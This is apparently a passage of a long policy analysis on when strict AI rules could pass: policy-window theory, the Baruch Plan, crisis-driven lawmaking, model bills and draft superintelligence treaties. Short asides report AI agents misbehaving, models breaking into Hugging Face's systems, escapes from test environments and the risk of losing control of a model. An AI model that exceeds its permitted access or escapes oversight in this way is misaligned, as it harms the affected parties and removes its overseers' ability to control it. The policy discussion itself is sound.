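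They also tested the theory on budgets by plotting the yearly percentage changes in sixty categories of American federal spending from 1947 to 2003. If government adjusted smoothly to events, the changes should have formed a bell curve. Instead, there was a tall, narrow peak of tiny changes, with fewer moderate changes than a bell curve would have and more very large ones. Researchers found the same shape in Britain, France, Germany, Denmark and Belgium. Budgets are easier to measure than rules, but they are only indirect evidence about a licensing law. Closer evidence comes from laws themselves, which, like budgets, change in sharper bursts than hearings, newspaper coverage and the introduction of bills. Baumgartner and colleagues attribute the difference to friction, meaning the effort and voting thresholds involved in acting on a problem once it has been noticed.

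The two theories lead to different expectations about AI. Kingdon's framework favours proposals that specialists have already debated and trimmed, such as mandatory testing. A verified treaty would probably miss the next window, however frightened people were, because its terms have not been worked out. Punctuated equilibrium suggests years of hearings and bills with few statutes, then perhaps a very large change after even a small event. Baumgartner and colleagues compare this to a sandpile, where one more grain can set off a landslide.

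Someone who accepted punctuated equilibrium would watch for a change in how politicians describe AI, for example from an economic prize and a race with China to a danger, and for new committees, courts or states taking up the issue. A campaign that fails in one place can succeed in another, as supporters of frontier AI laws did in California, New York and Illinois while Congress passed nothing. Federal preemption would close off all fifty states as alternatives to Congress. The theory also implies that the details of a law passed during a burst of change matter for a long time, since the institutions it creates often remain after attention moves on. The theory may fit AI imperfectly, because frontier AI is a young field that has had little time to form a settled policy monopoly.

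### The Baruch Plan of 1946

The attempt to put atomic energy under international control is a hard test of the hope that a crisis will make an AI treaty possible. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) examines the proposals made between 1944 and 1951. Within months of the bombing of Hiroshima, senior American officials were seriously considering giving up their country's monopoly on the atomic bomb. The paper attributes this openness partly to fear, since many people expected atomic weapons to destroy cities in any future major war. The world war had also discredited ordinary politics, governments were already founding new bodies such as the United Nations, and the scientists who had built the bomb were using their great prestige to campaign for international control.

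A detailed proposal was also ready by March 1946, from a committee under Dean Acheson of the State Department and David Lilienthal, a former head of a federal power agency. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer had largely drafted it. Under the plan, a UN authority would own the world's fissionable raw materials, run every dangerous facility, and license and inspect the remaining civilian facilities. The United States would hand over its bombs in the last of several stages.

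President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal, largely because Congress and conservatives found him acceptable. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for someone else's plan and changed it. His version removed the Security Council veto in atomic matters, threatened violators with swift punishment, and left mining and refining to private industry. It also began with a survey of Soviet resources, before the United States had to reveal anything comparable. On 14 June, Baruch told the UN's atomic energy commission, "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams, 2005). Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries destroy their atomic weapons, which only the United States had, within three months of a treaty taking effect. In December ten members of the commission voted for the American plan,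 and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

Support for international control had always been shallower than it looked. In an October 1945 poll, 67 percent of Americans wanted the major powers to agree never to use atomic bombs, but only 17 percent favoured control through the Security Council. Many officials backed international control only if the United States had to give up little. Stalin committed to building a bomb after August 1945 and opposed foreign inspections. Then, in February and March 1946, news broke of a Soviet spy ring, the Soviet Union missed a deadline to withdraw its troops from Iran, and Churchill gave the "Iron Curtain" speech. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that by the middle of the year the American administration had given up hope of agreement and was negotiating for propaganda purposes. Baruch therefore presented the plan when the window in Washington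 was closing or had already closed, and there is little sign that one ever opened in Moscow.

Zaidi and Dafoe call the Baruch Plan's failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. They doubt that better policymaking would have saved the plan. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have shown them where to bomb the Soviet programme, so no arrangement was acceptable to both governments. Changes that might have made a difference, they suggest, include equal military power between the two sides, or Stalin's death in 1945 followed by more accommodating successors. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One of them contrasts the Baruch Plan, which the Soviet Union saw as an attempt to preserve American dominance, with the later Non-Proliferation Treaty. That treaty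 became possible once each superpower was vulnerable to the other and both wanted to stop the weapons spreading.

On this evidence, a shock can make a government propose something it would normally have dismissed, without making the proposal acceptable to its rival. This is only one case, as Zaidi and Dafoe point out, and AI differs from nuclear weapons. Private companies build AI, a treaty on it would be harder to verify, and campaigners for a treaty have no equivalent of Hiroshima to point to. On the other hand, Zaidi and Dafoe, writing in 2021, thought that the two superpowers' interests had conflicted much more in 1946 than the great powers' interests did at the time of writing.

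### The window after ChatGPT

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, groups worried about frontier AI saw a chance to win binding rules. Two years later, Leicht (2024), in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, judged that the window had been too small for what they attempted. California's SB 1047, a frontier safety bill, had failed, and President Biden's executive order was in danger. The EU had passed its AI Act, but the effort had lost much goodwill, and the French government now actively opposed safety rules. The commitments of 2023 seemed mostly secure only in Britain. Leicht doubted that this work had made comprehensive safety legislation by 2028 much more likely.

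Leicht thought the advocates had made avoidable mistakes. They asked for rules on dangers that mostly did not exist yet, so companies would bear the costs immediately while nobody's life visibly improved. To justify such rules they had to describe alarming possibilities, and they lost credibility when the dangers did not appear as soon as expected. Some policymakers, for instance, became more worried about AI-designed pathogens than later evidence justified. Advocates also inherited their allies' political enemies, and their bills gave opponents a reason to organise. Leicht would have used the window to build, fund and protect government bodies such as the AI safety institutes, which met little resistance and could have given credible advice when the next window opened.

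Kingdon's framework suggests another explanation. Advocates were still working out what frontier AI rules should look like while attention was already high, so policymakers had little time to get used to their proposals. The exception was the EU, where advocates won their most substantial binding law. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in 2021, so they needed only to add general-purpose models to a bill already under consideration.

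Leicht concedes that this criticism assumes there will be later policy windows and that AI will become dangerous gradually, with warnings along the way. If 2022 to 2024 was the only window, or if the danger arrives suddenly, advocates should have pushed harder. The best reply to Leicht is that advocates could not know whether Leicht's assumptions would hold, and that anyone who feared a catastrophe within a few years had good reason not to save goodwill for later.

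The AI safety institutes were also a risky alternative. The British one survived a change of government, as Leicht would have hoped, and documented misbehaving AI agents in 2026. But the Trump administration removed the word "safety" from the American one's name in 2025. Leicht had warned that its link to Biden's executive order made it vulnerable, though it is not obvious how else supporters could have created it so quickly.

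Later events partly support each side. California adopted SB 53, and New York followed with a weakened version of its own bill, the RAISE Act, so the early defeats did not prevent all legislation. However, both laws fall well short of the comprehensive rules Leicht had in mind. Leicht was right that opponents would return better organised. By early 2026 they had a well-funded political action committee, Leading the Future, though the industry's growing wealth might have produced one anyway. The alarms of 2026 support Leicht most clearly, because they brought attention back and so showed that the first window was not the only one. They do not show whether a more cautious campaign in 2023 would have left advocates better placed to use the second.

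### Objections to the theory

Critics, including the policy scholar Paul Sabatier, complain that scholars usually identify windows afterwards, calling a window open if a law passed and closed or too small if it failed. Cairney and Zahariadis accept that researchers have not fully answered this objection. Even well-documented windows are hard to date. *You need to know about the Baruch Plan*, a June 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, puts the end of the opportunity for international control of atomic energy at the first Soviet atomic test in 1949, about three years after Zaidi and Dafoe think American officials gave up. Campaigners are unlikely to date a window more precisely while events are under way.

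The question remains open despite the large number of studies. Cairney and Zahariadis cite a review that found 311 meaningful applications of Kingdon's framework between 2000 and 2014, but most works that refer to it do so superficially. Case studies of successful reforms also cannot show how often the same conditions led to no reform. Baumgartner and colleagues acknowledge that their theory describes the overall pattern and cannot predict when the next burst of change will come or what it will produce.

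Predictions would be better evidence. Commons Library's *Assessing and opening policy windows* offers campaigners a checklist that covers, for example, whether a mobilised public and powerful insiders support the solution, and whether the institution that would carry it out is willing and able. To test the checklist, campaigns would have to record their scores before many different votes and compare them with the results. Leicht's forecast for 2027 can be tested in a similar way because it gives dates and reasons.

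Another objection is that advocates may help to create policy windows, which Kingdon understates by comparing them to surfers waiting for a wave. The evidence is good in local politics. Cairney and Zahariadis describe an entrepreneur who kept municipal emergency planning on the agenda after a near-disaster until the authorities acted, although the result was only $100,000 of equipment. In a study of school policy in Texas, the same people raised the problems and proposed the solutions, so the problem and policy streams were hardly separate. National cases are harder to judge because many other things happen at once. In late 1945, about thirty atomic scientists went to Washington to lobby, and they probably widened an opening that the bomb had created. If advocates can help to create windows, drafting a proposal and waiting is too passive, and the choice of which dangers to publicise also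 matters.

Kingdon studied the American federal government, where power is divided and anyone can try to attach an idea to a moving bill. Scholars have since applied his framework in at least 65 countries, and the broad idea seems to apply more widely than the details. In Britain, one party usually controls both the executive and the legislature, so a change of government may matter more than anything else in the politics stream. In a Chinese case that Cairney and Zahariadis discuss, senior leaders got involved in a proposal because the bureaucracy could not handle it through routine procedures, and they changed the rules. In the American system Kingdon described, the same technical difficulty would normally have kept the proposal from advancing.

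The policy window framework is even harder to apply to treaties. An AI agreement between the United States and China would need receptive leaders in Washington and Beijing at the same time, and both sides would need to have examined the terms beforehand. Outsiders can use the election calendar to roughly estimate when American politics may shift, but they have no comparable calendar for China.

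## Crises as openings for policy

Many supporters of strict AI rules expect a disaster to open the next policy window. The fullest statement of this view is *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), from Chatham House, an international affairs institute in London. It argues that binding international rules may become feasible only after an AI crisis, so governments and companies should prepare now for the months after one.

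### From deadlock to preparation

Wilkinson and colleagues argue that international cooperation on AI is deadlocked, and they doubt that better summits or clearer principles can break the deadlock. The United States can regulate its own companies, so it sees little reason to accept limits from abroad. China will not let outsiders examine its companies' training processes or model weights (the numbers a model learns in training). Most other countries want access to frontier AI more than they want to restrict it. International bodies cannot enforce rules, and regulators have far less money than the companies. In 2023, Britain committed £100 million over two years to its AI safety institute, while one industry estimate puts the largest cloud companies' capital spending for 2026 at $527 billion.

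A crisis could overcome political opposition to a measure by making inaction worse than agreement. For example, financial markets might freeze after a chain of AI failures, an autonomous weapon might attack the wrong target, or a company might lose control of a model. Governments would then have to decide quickly, and those who normally block such measures would find that harder.

The next premise is that governments in a crisis mostly use the institutions, powers and drafts they already have. Within five months of the Chernobyl reactor explosion in April 1986, countries adopted two conventions, one on early notification of nuclear accidents and one on emergency assistance. They negotiated both at the International Atomic Energy Agency, which had already published non-binding guidelines on the two subjects. If most crises work this way, the quality of the rules that follow depends largely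 on what people prepared beforehand. Wilkinson and colleagues call preparing for crises "explicitly second-best", because they would prefer governments to agree without a disaster.

The claim that policy is deadlocked until a crisis is easier to defend for treaties than for national laws. The EU and several American states adopted AI laws without a catastrophe. Even for treaties, the Chatham House paper includes a counterexample. The United States had drafted an amendment phasing down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of powerful greenhouse gases, years before countries adopted the Kigali Amendment in 2016. The paper uses this to show the value of having a draft ready, but a gradual change in governments' positions, rather than a sudden shock, made agreement possible.

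### Three crises compared

Wilkinson and colleagues chose three past crises for the differences between the responses to them.

| Crisis | In place beforehand | Adopted afterwards | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial crisis, 2007–08 | Central banks, finance ministries, the G20 group of large economies, the Financial Stability Forum | Bank rescues, the Financial Stability Board, the Basel III rules on bank capital, the Dodd-Frank Act in the United States | Poorer countries had little say in the new rules |
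| WannaCry cyberattack, 2017 | Britain's new National Cyber Security Centre, informal contacts among security experts | Central management of cyber emergencies in Britain | Very little new international governance |
| COVID-19 pandemic, from 2019 | The World Health Organization (WHO) and its emergency procedures | Separate national measures, vaccines, a Pandemic Agreement | International coordination, equal access to vaccines, lasting finance for preparedness |

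The financial crisis produced the most new policy. Banks failed and credit froze in all the major economies at once, so every government had a reason to cooperate. Officials understood how one bank's failure endangered others, and central banks had the authority to act quickly. Chatham House concludes that comprehensive rules are most likely after a crisis that harms all the major powers equally.

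WannaCry was a smaller shock. It was ransomware, which locks a computer's files and demands payment, and it infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. It disrupted about a third of National Health Service trusts in England and cost the service £92 million. Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier, but many organisations had not installed it. Because the problem was narrow and technical, experts could coordinate informally without waiting for political leaders to negotiate.

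Wilkinson and colleagues also credit WannaCry with helping to clarify which cyberattacks by states are unacceptable. The evidence for this is weak. Government experts at the UN had already agreed in 2015 that states should not damage one another's critical infrastructure, and the next group of experts failed to agree on a report in June 2017, a month after the attack.

COVID-19 shows that even an enormous crisis can change little. Estimates of excess deaths range from 19.2 million to 36.3 million. Governments nevertheless competed for vaccines, quarrelled over the origin of the virus and distrusted one another's experts. The WHO could not enforce its advice, and the later Pandemic Agreement leaves out important commitments or makes them non-binding.

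The pandemic is also the hardest case to reconcile with the claim that preparation decides the result. In October 2019, the Global Health Security Index ranked the United States and Britain as the two countries best prepared for an epidemic. Both then had more pandemic deaths per head than many countries ranked lower. Their plans and laboratories did not make up for leaders who were slow to use them or a public that did not trust official advice.

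Three cases are too few to show which conditions matter most, especially when researchers choose the conditions after seeing the results. They do suggest that turning an AI crisis into policy would be difficult, because the United States and China would probably not suffer equally from an AI accident, experts disagree about the risks, and no international body has clear responsibility for frontier models.

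### When focusing events change policy

In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland studied a larger set of disasters, using records of congressional hearings to compare what happened after earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Birkland narrowed the term "focusing event" to events that are fairly rare, affect a particular place or group, and become known to officials and the public at almost the same time.

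The policy response to a disaster depended heavily on who was already working on the problem. Seismologists and engineers wanted better earthquake policy and used each earthquake to argue for it. No comparable group advocated for better hurricane policy, so Congress talked mostly about relief for victims. Nuclear power had organised supporters and opponents, and the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island intensified their dispute without settling it.

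The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill broke a deadlock in Congress, which had argued for about fourteen years over who should pay for spills. The tanker ran aground in Alaska in March 1989. Pictures of oil-covered birds and beaches made the harm hard to deny, and legislators already had bills to work from. President George H. W. Bush signed the Oil Pollution Act seventeen months after the spill.

In *Lessons of Disaster* (2006), Birkland cautioned that a law passed after a disaster does not prove that anyone learned from the disaster, since people may have used it to promote an old proposal.

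AI policy resembles nuclear power policy more than earthquake policy, because companies and campaigners are both organised and would explain the same accident differently. Some AI harms would also make poor focusing events, meaning sudden events that draw attention to a problem. For example, if models slowly weakened people's ability to oversee important decisions, there might be no single moment when everyone noticed.

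### What Chatham House would prepare

Some of the recommendations are for individual governments, which should give AI safety institutes a formal, funded role in emergencies and pass laws that grant temporary powers once a defined trigger occurs. An agency could then demand data from a company or restrict the use of a system without waiting for a new statute. Chatham House adds that courts and legislatures must be able to scrutinise these powers.

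Developers should build ways to shut a system down, along with "circuit breakers" that interrupt a model when it starts to produce something dangerous, such as the missing step in making a chemical weapon. They should also tell governments more about what their models can do and how they fail, since private companies hold most of that information.

The paper recommends that countries draft agreements in advance, set up emergency contacts between leaders, and jointly investigate what caused an incident. The emergency contacts are modeled on the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up after the Cuban missile crisis. It also recommends that governments hold exercises to rehearse their response, including how they would explain the crisis to the public. Governments should help poorer countries take part so that richer ones do not simply impose the new rules on them, as happened after the 2008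 financial crisis.

Some of these steps require the cooperation that the paper considers close to impossible. To have a treaty ready, for instance, states must agree in advance on its main obligations. Wilkinson and colleagues reply that agreeing on a draft commits nobody, so governments can postpone the hardest questions about enforcement and sovereignty. This could work for definitions and accident-reporting procedures, but it is less convincing for inspections, because the postponed questions are the ones that caused the deadlock. The domestic recommendations avoid this problem, since a country can give its own regulator emergency powers without other countries' agreement.

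### Three American precedents

Advocates of *pre-positioning* want to have proposals, relationships and explanations ready before an opening comes. In *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, the Substack writer gabsherm argues for this approach in the US Congress, claiming that existing drafts and trusted people determine the content of crisis legislation "almost entirely". As evidence, gabsherm cites three laws passed after the financial crash of 2008, a major hack in 2020 and the attacks of 11 September 2001, but the histories of these laws support a weaker claim.

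**The bank rescue of 2008.** In February 2008, Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson asked staff to work on emergency options with the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, according to a draft history from Brookings (2018). This work produced the "break the glass" memo, which went through more than a dozen versions in March and April, as its co-author, the Treasury economist Swagel (2009), recalls. The memo's options were to buy the banks' bad mortgage assets, insure them, buy stakes in the banks, or refinance risky home loans. The memo described a $500 billion fund, and Swagel saw no chance that Congress would approve it while the economy was still growing. He thought Paulson and the Federal Reserve's chairman would first have to announce that the financial system was close to collapse, and by then it might be too late.

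The investment bank Lehman Brothers failed on 15 September. Five days later, the Treasury sent Congress a three-page bill requesting $700 billion to buy mortgage assets. gabsherm dates this bill to months before the crisis, apparently confusing it with the memo. The House rejected an expanded version on 29 September by 228 votes to 205, and the S&P 500 share index fell almost 9 percent that day. Congress passed an amended bill on 3 October, creating the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP).

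Within two weeks, Paulson had switched from buying assets to buying stakes in banks. The memo had listed that option, but officials still had to write most of the terms in four days. Swagel believes no House Republican would have voted for such a plan at the start, because opponents would have called it nationalisation. Even during a financial panic, then, the order in which officials proposed measures determined what could pass. The memo helped mainly by giving officials alternatives they had already considered, and the law was broad enough to let them change course.

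**Cyber incident reporting.** Congress created the Cyberspace Solarium Commission in a 2018 defence law and asked it how to defend the country against serious cyberattacks. The commission published its report, with 82 recommendations, on 11 March 2020 (Cyberspace Solarium Commission, 2020). By July, staff had turned many of these into 54 legislative proposals, including one for a national law on reporting cyber incidents (Cyberspace Solarium Commission, *Legislative Proposals*, 2020).

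In December 2020, the public learned that hackers had used software from SolarWinds to enter government and corporate networks. In May 2021, a ransomware attack shut down the Colonial Pipeline, a major source of fuel for the East Coast. Later that month, the conservative Heritage Foundation (2021) called the commission's proposals a "commendable starting point" for legislation. President Biden signed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act on 15 March 2022, two years after the commission's report.

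Once the government's cybersecurity agency issues a final rule, the act will require operators of critical infrastructure to report serious incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026) puts the deadline for that rule in autumn 2025. The agency missed it and then aimed for September 2026, as SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) reported. On 10 November the rule was still waiting for White House review, according to Mascellino (2026) in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, so companies still did not have to comply with the law's main requirement more than four and a half years after it passed.

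gabsherm also states that the government implemented roughly 80 percent of the commission's recommendations over five years. That figure is too high. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, tracks them, and in 2024 it counted 48 percent as fully implemented and another 32 percent as close. A year later, FDD's *2025 Annual Report on Implementation* (2025) put the fully implemented share at only 35 percent. Nearly a quarter of the completed reforms had lost that status, partly because of cuts to staff and budgets. The tracker also has a category for stalled ideas that are "ready to be taken up if future crises spur action", which is a fair description of pre-positioning.

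President George W. Bush signed the **PATRIOT Act**, a surveillance law, on 26 October 2001, 45 days after the attacks on New York and Washington. Some of its main provisions had been proposed before the attacks. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, the Clinton administration asked for wider powers to follow a suspect from one telephone to another, but Congress left them out of the law it passed in 1996. In 2000 the administration proposed applying to the internet the rules for recording which numbers a telephone dials. The Justice Department could therefore send Congress a long list of proposals within days of the attacks. The Senate passed the final bill by 98 votes to 1.

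Treasury officials, Justice Department lawyers, and the staff of a commission chaired by a sitting senator and a sitting congressman wrote most of these texts. gabsherm concedes that all three laws came from relationships within government. They are therefore good evidence that prepared officials can shape a crisis law, but poor evidence that outside campaigners can. An AI group that wants to use a crisis probably needs a legislator or an agency to adopt its draft first, as Hawley and Blumenthal did with mandatory testing. Its opponents can also prepare. gabsherm counts more than 3,500 registered federal lobbyists working on AI, and safety groups could not match most of them with their own staff.

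### The dangers of relying on a crisis

The most serious danger is that the first large AI crisis might be irreparable. The financial system recovered after 2008, and hospitals restored their files after WannaCry. An engineered pandemic or an AI system that people could not shut down might leave no later opportunity to legislate. Swagel's worry that the Treasury could ask for help only when it was too late applies more strongly here.

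Planners can answer that some crises will be recoverable, and that shutdown tools and emergency powers would also limit the damage from a severe one. The strength of this answer depends on how likely the first crisis is to be recoverable. Suppose the chance is 70 percent, and preparation raises the chance of good rules after a recoverable crisis from 10 to 40 percent. Preparation then adds 21 percentage points (0.7 × 0.3) to the overall chance of getting good rules. If the chance of a recoverable crisis is only 20 percent, preparation adds 6 points. Someone who believes the lower figure should put more effort into winning rules before any crisis, even if the odds are poor.

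Laws made in a hurry can also be bad or repressive. The Treasury's three-page bill would have prevented any court from reviewing the secretary's decisions. Congress removed that immunity and added a special inspector general and an oversight panel, so legislators can correct a draft even under pressure. But *An Assessment of TARP Assistance to Financial Institutions* (Calomiris and Khan, 2015) notes that the hearings kept to Paulson's proposal and that Congress did not invite independent experts with other ideas. The PATRIOT Act did more lasting harm. The government relied on one of its sections to collect records of millions of Americans' telephone calls, and Congress did not end that programme until 2015.

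*After the AI Crash* (2026), a university policy paper on a possible collapse in AI investment, recommends debating reforms before the crash, because lawmakers in a rush put off any that take time to work out. Preparing early helps prevent careless drafting but does less to prevent repression. Officials had prepared much of the PATRIOT Act before the September 11 attacks, which made it easier to pass. After an AI disaster, a security agency might similarly have a plan ready to monitor everyone who uses powerful models.

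Advocates can write expiry dates and court review into their drafts before a crisis, when they have time to think. Expiry dates are a weak protection, though. Congress set many of the PATRIOT Act's surveillance powers to lapse at the end of 2005, but made most of them permanent in 2006.

Office-holders and their critics may also compete to define how serious a crisis was, what caused it and what should follow. Arjen Boin, Paul 't Hart and Allan McConnell studied fifteen such disputes for a 2009 article on *crisis exploitation*, their term for deliberately using a crisis to change support for politicians or policies. A leader who can blame outside forces has a better chance of surviving politically, so critics try to trace the cause to a decision or a policy. Press coverage and the kind of inquiry that follows influence who wins.

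Both sides could use an AI accident to support their case. The developer could blame a careless customer or a foreign hacker. Supporters of licensing could say that the model should never have been on sale, and their opponents could reply that the country needs better AI to defend itself. Joint investigations, as Chatham House proposes, would help to settle the technical facts, and disclosure by companies helps too. OpenAI itself reported that its models had broken into part of Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, as LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes, so no outside accuser was needed to establish the basic facts. But agreement on the facts does not settle which policy should follow, and the fifteen cases suggest that politicians will fight hardest over the choice of policy.

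A long series of small incidents might make people less alarmed. Each one that ends without serious harm can seem to show that existing safeguards work, and reporters may lose interest in repeated escapes from test environments. The history of cyber incident reporting gives some reason to doubt this, since Congress acted after SolarWinds, Colonial Pipeline and the fear of Russian attacks during the invasion of Ukraine. Repeated shocks seem to have kept attention on the issue. But those were large events with visible victims, and a run of near misses may have a different effect. Planners can at least keep a public record of small incidents so that people can see whether they are becoming more frequent or severe.

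People who expect to gain from a disaster may start to welcome it. They might exaggerate a minor accident, or put less effort into preventing a serious one because they think the public needs a warning. Wilkinson and colleagues say that crises are not desirable, and several of their proposals, including monitoring and shutdown tools, would make a crisis less likely or less severe. The Treasury officials who wrote the 2008 memo were also trying to stabilise the banks at the time. Still, an advocate whose preferred law can pass only after a catastrophe has a reason to welcome one, and opponents will point this out.

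Raising the alarm can also do harm. To get the money from Congress in September 2008, Paulson and the Federal Reserve's chairman had to warn that the economy was in grave danger. Swagel thinks the warning and the sight of Congress struggling to respond must have contributed to the sudden fall in spending that followed.

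## Work that can be done before a measure can pass

Writing a licensing law, or developing a way to check compliance with a treaty, can take longer than a policy window stays open. Suppose a window for a strict AI law has a 20 percent chance of opening each year, which gives a 48.8 percent chance (1 − 0.8<sup>3</sup>) that at least one opens within three years. If each window lasts three months and a usable bill takes nine months to write, a group that starts writing when a window opens will finish six months after it closes. A group that starts now misses only windows that open in the next six months. If windows are equally likely to open at any time of year, it has about a 43 percent chance (1 − 0.8<sup>2.5</sup>) of having its bill ready for a window that opens within the three years, though the bill may still fail.

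Before strict rules can pass, their supporters write bills and treaties, develop verification methods, try to give governments more expertise and information, and design commitments that apply only if a stated trigger occurs.

### A model bill

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a small advocacy group in Washington, published a complete federal bill in April 2024 and a revised version a year later. CAIP's executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, pointed out that Senators Hawley and Blumenthal had published only a one-page framework when the first version came out.

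The 2024 bill sorted AI systems into tiers, at first mainly by the computation used to train them. Developers would have no duties for systems trained with less than 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Above that threshold, they would have to register their training plan, test the model every month, and stop training and report if the model scored 80 percent on any of the specified benchmarks. The most worrying systems would need four separate permits, for the hardware, the training, possession of the model's weights and the release. A new federal agency would score each application.

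In *RTFB*, Zvi Mowshowitz went through the text clause by clause. Mowshowitz thought the computing threshold was too low and worried most about the agency's discretion. The agency could consider an applicant's reputation, so it could refuse a company that had met every written requirement. Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the whole scheme unconstitutional.

The second version of the bill relied less on officials and more on private auditors, which Green-Lowe said would make it friendlier to Republicans. According to the Center for AI Policy (2025), the bill exempted any developer that spent less than $1 billion on training and required others to hire independent auditors to examine their frontier systems. A new office would review each audit and could demand more safeguards before issuing a permit to release the system. The bill also included emergency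 powers, with compensation for innocent parties. Green-Lowe adds that groups of people could sue over an AI disaster that cost them at least $1 billion.

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) had practical reasons for writing specific numbers and mechanisms into its bill. Congressional staff often asked which department would run the new office, a detail that a bill must settle even if a policy paper can leave it open. While looking for an answer, CAIP learned that the National Institute of Standards and Technology does not regulate companies and did not want to start enforcing AI safety rules. A full text also lets critics find faults before a vote, as Mowshowitz did. CAIP's *Model Legislation* (2025) presents the bill as roughly the minimum needed to protect humanity, but lets legislators use all or part of it, with or without crediting CAIP.

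The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) ran out of money in 2025. In its last normal week, it completed an estimate of what the bill would cost the government and companies, according to its *AI Policy Weekly #77*. It had held 406 meetings with congressional offices in less than two years. Those offices had accepted its edits to three bills, none of which passed. Green-Lowe had expected the same offices to ask for advice after a "warning shot", an AI accident serious enough to alarm them, but the group no longer existed when the alarms came in 2026.

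Others were doing similar work by the summer of 2026, although one former employee lamented that no advocacy group was still developing a legal framework this strong. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed the FRONTIER Act in July. Under the bill, a federal official would license private auditors, and every very large developer would have to retain one, according to a summary from Rep. Trahan's office (2026). An auditor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the responsible secretary, who could consider an emergency order. CAIP's bill had also combined private audits with emergency powers, but the resemblance doesn't show that Trahan's staff used it.

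In August 2026 the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) published a federal blueprint, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*. The rules it proposes would cover only a handful of well-funded developers, let states set stricter ones, and expire after nine years unless Congress renewed them.

### Draft treaties on superintelligence

Several groups have also drafted treaties. MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* explains that MIRI drafted one partly because members of Congress had asked what legislation would help. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) give the fullest version in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They argue that world leaders who decide to act will need measures they can negotiate and adopt quickly.

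Under this draft, the United States and China would forbid new training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Any run between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> would need their approval and monitoring. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, used about four times the upper limit. People could continue to use existing models, including those trained above the limit.

The draft relies on controlling chips because specialised chips are easier to track than software. Owners would have to move any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025) into a monitored facility. Governments would also restrict research into better training methods, because developers could otherwise keep improving their models despite a ban on large training runs.

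MIRI's *Summary* (2026) covers the draft's fifteen articles. The two governments would form a council that decides unanimously, and a technical body under it would track chips and update the limits. A country could withdraw with 12 months' notice. If other measures failed, countries could use cyberattacks or military force against a facility developing superintelligence.

Many of these provisions come from earlier agreements. The short-notice inspections follow the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the rules for gathering chips in a few places draw on START I, a 1991 treaty on nuclear weapons. A negotiator can therefore show that governments have accepted similar terms before, though not for a technology that so much ordinary business depends on.

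Drafters disagree most visibly about compute thresholds. Miotti and Wasil's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) has two, one for a moratorium and one for regulation. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) compares the levels at which various proposals would start to impose controls. Miotti and Wasil's proposal would start at 10<sup>21</sup> operations and PauseAI's at 10<sup>25</sup>, which is 10,000 times as high. Even PauseAI's threshold is a tenth of the one in California's disclosure law.

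Scher and colleagues accept that neither government is ready to sign. They propose starting with smaller steps, and MIRI's summary describes a possible sequence. The two countries first promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure and begin to track their own chips. They then open secure channels between officials and warn each other of major training runs. They test verification together and negotiate limits only after taking these steps.

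A detailed treaty text doesn't show that a treaty is the right remedy. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by two leaders of MIRI, argues that superintelligence would kill everyone. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) objects that the book argues much less fully for its claims that a treaty is the best way to prevent this and that governments must adopt one now. Scher and colleagues partly answer this objection by estimating that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months.

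### How drafts go out of date

The numbers in a draft measure can become obsolete before it can pass. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability level falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued for three years, a developer could match a model trained today with 10<sup>24</sup> operations by using about 3.7 × 10<sup>22</sup>. Inspectors who now need to monitor clusters of 16 H100 chips would then have to monitor clusters with less computing power than one H100 to provide the same level of assurance.

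Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the required computation by a factor of about seven, which equals nearly two years of ordinary progress. Scher and colleagues think their agreement would probably work if governments adopted it soon, but might not if they waited.

Drafters can respond by letting someone change the thresholds. CAIP's 2024 bill required the new agency to review them every year. In Miotti and Wasil's treaty, the member states would meet at least annually to do the same. MIRI's draft goes further by letting the head of the technical body change important thresholds for up to 30 days in an emergency, after which the council must approve the changes. California's law is weaker because it only requires a state department to report each year, from 2027, on whether the definitions need updating (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).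 The report doesn't itself change them.

Opponents can attack this flexibility by saying that the law gives officials unlimited discretion. A fixed number is easier to defend in a debate but less likely to remain useful.

Political assumptions can become outdated just as quickly. CAIP rewrote its bill after only a year, when Republicans had taken control of Washington. A group that wants a text ready for use therefore has to pay people to keep it up to date, which CAIP could no longer do after 2025.

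### Verification methods

Engineers can work on verification before governments agree on what to verify. In their November 2024 survey of verification methods, Scher and Thiergart assumed that a cheating government might spend billions of dollars to avoid detection. The methods they surveyed have different lead times.

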